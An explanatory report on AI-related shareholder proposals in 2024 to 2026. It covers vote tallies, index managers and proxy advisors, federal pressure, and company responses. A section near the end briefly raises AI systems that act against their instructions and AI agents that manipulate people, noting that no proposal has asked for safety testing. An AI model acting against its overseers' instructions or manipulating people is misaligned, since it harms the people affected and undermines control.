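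### Votes at six other companies

Most AI proposals go to technology companies. Glass Lewis found only three exceptions among the 2025 and 2026 proposals on companies' use of AI: Berkshire Hathaway, Walmart and the electric utility Southern Company. The table also includes IBM, Tesla and Shopify. Rule 14a-8 does not apply to Shopify, a Canadian e-commerce company.

| Company | Request | Support |
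|---|---|---|
| Berkshire Hathaway, 2025 | Board committee on AI risk | 3.56% |
| Tesla, 2025 | Board authorization to invest in xAI | about 54%, but did not pass |
| IBM, 2026 | Report on removing bias from AI models | 2.4% |
| Southern Company, 2026 | Report on who pays for data center infrastructure | below 50% |
| Walmart, 2026 | Report on how AI and automation affect workers | 4.95% (preliminary) |
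| Shopify, 2026 | Company-wide AI policy | 13.86% |

The proponent at IBM had the opposite concern from the unions that wrote to Apple. The proposal, reproduced in PRI's *Report on AI bias at INTERNATIONAL BUSINESS MACHINES (IBM) CORPORATION*, asks whether trying to avoid "disparate impact" makes a model's answers less accurate. Disparate impact is a legal term for a practice that puts one group at a disadvantage without singling it out. The proposal won 2.4% of the vote, close to the 1.6% average for proposals from critics of corporate social and environmental programs, a figure that Mishra (2026), in *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus*, takes from ISS data. IBM's shareholders were not simply deferring to the board, since 37.3% voted at the same meeting for a right to act by written consent, according to IBM's report of the results.

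United for Respect filed the Walmart proposal and was also behind the floor proposal at Amazon for a worker council on AI, which won 0.001%. Walmart printed its proposal on the ballot, and Walmart (2026) reported support nearly 5,000 times higher. The two requests differed, but the printed ballot probably explains most of the gap. The Walton family owns roughly 45% of Walmart, so if the family voted against the report, about a tenth of the other votes were in favor. Ava Williams, an overnight worker in Spokane, Washington, spoke for the proposal and said standards set by AI were causing "injuries, burnout, and high turnover", according to Reuters' *Walmart investors reject AI workplace report* (2026).

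The proposal at Southern concerned the financial risk of building for AI data centers. As You Sow's *Southern Co* (2025) says that AI data centers account for 80% of the new electricity demand the company projects in Georgia, where it has proposed $20 billion of construction. If the data centers do not arrive, households and small businesses could end up paying for that construction. Southern's board replied that regulators approve its plans and that its contracts include minimum bills, termination payments and collateral, according to Boardroom Alpha's *Southern Co* (2026). The proponents said that only a small subset of the large customers under contract had such terms. A report could settle that disagreement by giving the percentage that do. ISS counted no environmental or social proposal that passed in the first half of 2026, so the May vote at Southern fell short of a majority.

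The AI proposal that came closest to passing, at Tesla, differed from the others because it asked the company to invest in xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, and did not ask about risk. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Shareholders Didn’t Approve of Investment in Musk’s xAI* (2025) reports 1.06 billion votes for, 916 million against and 473 million abstentions. The proposal won 54% of the votes cast for or against, but only 43% under Tesla's bylaws, which count abstentions as votes against.

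Shareholders at the same meeting rejected two proposals that would have limited Tesla's use of Texas laws against small proponents, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Investors Reject Proposals to Trim Use of Texas Laws* (2025). According to IANS's *Tesla shareholders to vote on Musk board seat* (2026), the ballot for December 3, 2026 had only management's items, on directors, executive pay and the auditor.

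### Why requests for reports do better

| What the proponent asked for | Examples |
|---|---|
| A report | Netflix 2024, 43.3%; Apple 2024, 37.5%; Microsoft on human rights 2025, 26.3% |
| An impact assessment | Palantir 2026, 12.5% (about 25% of outside votes); Meta 2026, 6.6% (at least 17%) |
| A company-wide AI policy | Shopify 2026, 13.9% (at least 23%) |
| A board committee or charter change | Amazon 2024, 9.7%; Alphabet 2026, 3.7%; Berkshire 2025, 3.6% |
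| A limit on sales | Amazon 2019, about 2.4% |

Amazon's 2019 meeting allows the cleanest comparison, because shareholders voted on two proposals about the same product on the same day. One asked the company to stop selling facial recognition software to governments unless the board concluded that it did not contribute to rights violations. The other asked for an independent study of those risks. The study proposal won about 27.5% of the vote, more than eleven times the share for the proposal to stop sales.

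An investor can vote for a report without knowing whether the board handles AI well, since the report is how the investor would find out. The asset manager Anima gave roughly this reason for supporting the Southern proposal, in a statement on PRI's *Report on Data Center Costs*. To vote for a new committee, an investor has to judge that it would oversee AI better than the current arrangement, and outside shareholders rarely have evidence for that.

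At Berkshire the proponent wanted a committee of independent directors to cover the company's own operations, its portfolio companies and new investments, according to PRI's *Charter committee to address risks of AI development and deployment*. Stempel (2025) reported in *Berkshire Hathaway director Olson to step down, Buffett opposes shareholder proposals* that the board said this would not suit Berkshire's decentralized culture. The objection was serious because Berkshire lets its subsidiaries set their own policies. Even without Warren Buffett's votes, about 30% of the total, support would have been only around 5%.

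In June 2026, SHARE presented proposals at Alphabet and Shopify for the pension plan of the United Church of Canada. It asked Alphabet to have its audit committee oversee AI, and Shopify to adopt a policy of respecting human rights when it uses AI. Adopting a policy binds a company more than publishing a report does, yet the Shopify proposal won about 23% of outside votes, compared with about 8% at Alphabet. (The Shopify estimate assumes that chief executive Tobi Lütke, who has 40% of the votes, opposed the proposal.) Alphabet already had a committee structure for AI. Shopify's board said the company did not need "a policy document detached from our practices" (The Canadian Press, *Shopify shareholders shoot down proposal to create AI policy*, 2026), in effect confirming that it had no policy.

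Requests for structural change sometimes win more votes than requests for disclosure. Mishra reports that requests to abolish dual-class shares averaged 28.4% in 2026, while requests to publish results separately for each class averaged 17.3%. ISS suggests that investors may have no policy yet on the newer request, or may think they can calculate the separate results themselves. After decades of votes on one share, one vote, most large investors have a settled position on it. They have no comparable standard for which directors should oversee AI, so a proponent who picks a committee is asking them to accept an untested design.

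### Who casts the votes

Southern has no controlling founder, but votes on its shareholder proposals depend heavily on a few asset managers. According to Boardroom Alpha's figures, added up across each firm's units, Vanguard holds 8.8% of the stock, BlackRock 7.1%, State Street 5.9% and Geode 2.3%, for a total of about 24%. If holders of 80% of the shares vote, these four managers cast about 30% of the votes, and a proposal they all oppose would need about 72% of the remaining votes to win a majority.

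BlackRock opposes nearly every proposal of this kind. Morrison (2026), in *BlackRock Releases Investment Stewardship Report*, gives its 2025 record:

| Subject of the shareholder proposal | Voted on worldwide | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 455 | 89 (20%) |
| Effects on people and climate | 352 | 3 (1%) |

If BlackRock classed AI proposals in the second row, it supported at most three of them worldwide that year. Its two main reasons for opposing proposals in that row were that the company already had processes to deal with the risk or that the request was too prescriptive. Requests for a report tend to meet the first objection, and requests for a committee the second. BlackRock's guidelines also rule out proposals that seek to "micromanage companies", according to Cooley's *Key Updates in BlackRock’s and Vanguard’s Updated Voting Guidelines*. That is close to the test SEC staff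 used for exclusion, so a proposal that survived staff review could meet a similar objection from the largest voters.

In the 2024 season, Vanguard supported none of about 400 environmental and social proposals at US companies. But the index managers do oppose boards when shareholders' rights are at stake. Cooley found that in 2024 and 2025, BlackRock voted for board proposals to reincorporate in Nevada 25% of the time, Vanguard 17% and State Street never. The managers' reluctance to support AI proposals therefore reflects their view of the subject more than a habit of trusting management.

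Norges Bank Investment Management has been more willing than the index managers to vote for AI proposals. It supported proposals at Apple and Palantir, and it has published what it expects of companies on AI governance. But its holdings are too small to offset the index managers' votes.

Large asset managers sometimes split their votes. BlackRock has separate teams for its index funds and its active funds, and it lets eligible clients choose a different voting policy. Other managers are also passing some votes to their investors. *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026) reports that more than 900 funds offered such a choice by June 2026, up from about 400 a year earlier. About 400,000 people had enrolled, still too few to change the result at a company worth trillions of dollars.

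Companies have found a way to get more small shareholders' votes cast with the board. In September 2026 the SEC cleared a Tesla program that automatically votes retail shares with the board, according to *Tesla (TSLA) wins SEC OK to auto-vote retail shares with board* (Lambert, 2026). Suppose 30 million votes favor an AI report and 70 million oppose it. If the program adds 20 million shares whose owners used not to vote, support falls from 30% to 25% although no investor has changed their mind. If the proposal needs 25% to be resubmitted, a few million more of these shares could let the company leave the subject off the ballot.

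### Advice from ISS and Glass Lewis, and federal pressure

Votes follow the proxy advisors' recommendations closely. Cooley compared average support in 2026 according to whether ISS had recommended a vote for the proposal.

| Type of proposal | ISS in favor | ISS against |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 41% | 17% |
| Social | 34% | 10% |
| Environmental | 33% | 14% |
| From critics of environmental and social programs | 24% | 3% |

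Some of the gap would exist without ISS, because its analysts and the fund managers read the same proposals and often reach the same view. But the 24-point gap on social proposals is larger than the total support most AI proposals win.

Both advisors supported the AFL-CIO's request at Apple in 2024, arguing that more transparency would help shareholders judge the risks at little cost to the company. In its 2025 guidelines, Glass Lewis asks companies that develop or use AI to have a clear framework for overseeing it. Where poor oversight of AI has caused material harm to shareholders, it may recommend votes against the directors responsible. That policy applies only after shareholders have been harmed, so it might not cover a model that injured people outside the company without hurting its stock.

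The federal government has pressured both large shareholders and proxy advisors. An investor that owns more than 5% of a company must disclose the stake, and a passive investor can do so on a short form, Schedule 13G. In February 2025, SEC staff said an investor could lose the right to use that form by pressuring management, for example by making its support for directors depend on a change in social or environmental policy. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly paused their meetings with companies while they studied the guidance.

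The guidance left investors free to vote for any proposal, but it made it riskier for large investors to tell a board that they would stop supporting directors who ignored a vote on an AI proposal. An index manager with 8% of the stock now has to be careful about saying this, though a pension fund with 0.1% can still say it openly.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the SEC to review its rules on proxy advisors, the Federal Trade Commission to look into possible unfair or anticompetitive practices by them, and the Labor Department to consider the duties of advisors to pension plans. The order itself changed no rules. Glass Lewis had already announced that from 2027 it would replace its single set of standard recommendations with several viewpoints for clients to choose from. That could weaken its 30% threshold, since boards are less likely to fear an automatic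 response if each client can choose a different one.

### Why average support fell

Glass Lewis calculated the average for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, and Mishra reports a market-wide figure from ISS.

| Average support for AI proposals | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon and Meta | 21.4% | 9.8% | 7.6% |
| All US companies, January to June | not given | 10.4% | 7.8% |

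The two declines have different causes. Most of the drop between 2025 and 2026 comes from a change in what proponents filed. Three requests came to a vote at the same company in both years: training data at Alphabet and Meta, and data centers at Amazon. Their average support fell half a point, from 14.1% to 13.6%, while support for all AI proposals at the three companies fell 2.2 points.

New and weaker proposals account for the rest. SHARE's audit committee request and the worker council proposal at Amazon did especially badly. If the council proposal was one of ten or eleven that Glass Lewis counted, leaving it out would raise the 2026 average to about 8.4% and erase more than a third of that year's decline.

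The 2026 decline also came while support for shareholder proposals was generally rising. Mishra found that support for climate proposals rose from 12.1% to 18.2%. Excluding proposals from critics of corporate social programs, average support for environmental and social proposals rose slightly, from 14.3% to 15.2%. Broadridge, which processes votes for brokers, found that support for shareholder proposals of all kinds rose from 24.3% to 27.9%, according to Randall. If fund managers had still been withdrawing support in 2026, those averages would probably have fallen too.

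The much larger drop from 2024 to 2025 is harder to explain by the mix of proposals alone. Microsoft's shareholders voted on nearly the same training data request in December 2024 and December 2025, and support fell from about 36% to 13.4%. The Microsoft votes help test several explanations that ISS and others offer for falling support.

Better disclosure by companies is a popular answer, and it has worked at least once, when Apple's statement about users' private data satisfied Morningstar Sustainalytics. But Microsoft published its first AI transparency report seven months before the 36% vote, so investors who thought such a report was enough could have voted against the proposal then.

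BlackRock's retreat from environmental and social proposals came too early to explain the fall in support after the Apple vote. ESG Dive reports that BlackRock supported over 40% of these proposals in 2021, then 21%, 7% and 4% in the next three seasons, and under 2% in 2025. It was already voting against nearly all of them by early 2024, when the Apple request won 37.5% of the vote, so other managers must have withdrawn their support later.

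Narrower wording does not explain the difference in support either. The requests at Apple and Netflix were very broad, and many later ones dealt with a single risk. But the best-supported AI proposals of 2025 and 2026 were specific too, such as those on human rights due diligence at Microsoft and data centers at Amazon. Mishra concludes that investors increasingly favor proposals tied to a particular company's risks.

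The remaining explanations are political pressure and the proxy advisors. The SEC staff issued its guidance to large holders between the two Microsoft votes, so the timing fits, but the guidance did not restrict voting. A change in ISS's advice would fit the size of the drop. Support fell by about 23 points, and in Cooley's data, proposals that ISS supports get 21 to 24 points more than similar proposals that it opposes. If ISS backed the request in 2024 and opposed it in 2025, that alone could account for most of the fall. The votes and recommendations are on record, so a researcher with access to ISS's reports could check this, which would be more useful than another year of averages.

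The 2025 average also partly reflects changes in the proposals and their filers. That year, the training data request, filed by a conservative group, joined the ballots at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. The 2024 ballots had been mostly about discrimination, deepfakes and advertising.

### No votes on loss of control

Most AI proposals have been about misinformation, training data, labor, human rights and energy. Mishra's list of 2026 subjects covers data center expansion, privacy, misinformation and the workforce. The eight proposals that Boardroom Alpha describes at Alphabet, Meta, IBM and Walmart cover the same range of subjects. None of the eight asks a company to test its most capable models for dangerous abilities, report the results of such tests, or explain how it would keep control of a system that acted against its instructions.

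A few proposals come near the subject. The Berkshire proposal quoted federal guidelines on AI safety and cited Buffett's warning that AI development may be irreversible, but it asked for a committee on AI risk in general. SHARE told Shopify's shareholders that AI agents could manipulate people and make mistaken transactions. The Presbyterian Church's request at Palantir dealt with military use. In each, the danger comes from how people or companies use the technology, or from ordinary errors.

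Even small long-term shareholders could have filed proposals at Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, which build or deploy some of the most capable AI models. The proposals came from unions, churches, pension funds, climate groups and conservative organizations, which raised concerns they already had. The AI developers most closely associated with catastrophic risk were also private companies until recently, or still are.

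Judging by the record, such a proposal would do better asking for a report than for a safety committee or a halt to development. The proponent would also need to identify a gap, since Alphabet's board already cites its internal red-team exercises and outside evaluators, and BlackRock tends to accept a board's word that a process exists. A proposal could ask Alphabet to publish what those evaluators found and whether any finding delayed a release, evidence the company probably has but has not fully published. With ISS's support, such a proposal might win a third of outside votes at Alphabet or Meta if it did as well as the average social proposal that ISS backed in 2026. The reported figure, which includes the founders' votes, would be about half that or less.

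### What companies changed

| Response | Example | Support | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted a commitment | Netflix | 43.3% (2024) | Told production partners in 2025 not to use generative AI to replace performances or union-covered work without consent |
| Negotiated a withdrawal | UnitedHealth | no vote | Published its AI principles, governance structure and an independent assessment in 2024 |
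| Published a new report | Microsoft | 26.3% (2025) | Summarized its investigation of the Israeli defense ministry's use of its services in June 2026 |
| Changed nothing | Palantir | 12.5% (2026) | Refused to carry out the human rights assessment |

The UnitedHealth agreement has the clearest link between a proposal and a result. Netflix and Microsoft both had other reasons to act.

Investors made similar human rights requests at Microsoft and Palantir, and about a quarter of outside votes at each company were in favor. Outside support therefore cannot explain why the companies behaved so differently.

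The threat to directors does not explain the difference well either. Palantir's founders can protect its board, but Microsoft's directors also had little to fear from the vote. Microsoft did face pressure from the press, European privacy law and its own employees. Palantir sells mainly to the kind of customer that worried the proponents, so a critical assessment would threaten much more of its revenue than of Microsoft's.

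Canadian proponents have had similar results without the US rule. McLauchlan (2026) reports in *Shopify shareholders vote down responsible AI proposal* that the Quebec investor group MÉDAC urged 14 companies to sign the federal government's voluntary AI code of conduct. Shareholders rejected the request at nine companies, and MÉDAC withdrew others after discussions, including its request to Power Corporation of Canada. Outsiders could easily verify whether a company had signed, so signing is a better bargaining demand than a general promise of more disclosure. McLauchlan concludes that few AI proposals have led to meaningful action.

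The approach that worked at UnitedHealth is becoming less available in the United States. Mishra's figures, counted through June 30 of each year, show how outcomes for environmental and social proposals changed.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | 482 | 275 |
| Withdrawn by the proponent | 132 (27%) | 54 (20%) |
| Omitted by the company | 111 (23%) | 59 (21%) |
| On the ballot | 239 (50%) | 162 (59%) |

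Fewer filings explain most of the fall in withdrawals, but the withdrawal rate fell too. ISS thinks companies have become less willing to negotiate because they expect low support. It also thinks more proponents now talk to companies privately before filing, and any agreements they reach that way would not appear in the count. An agreement that nobody files or publishes may still improve a company's safety practices, but other shareholders cannot hold the company to it.
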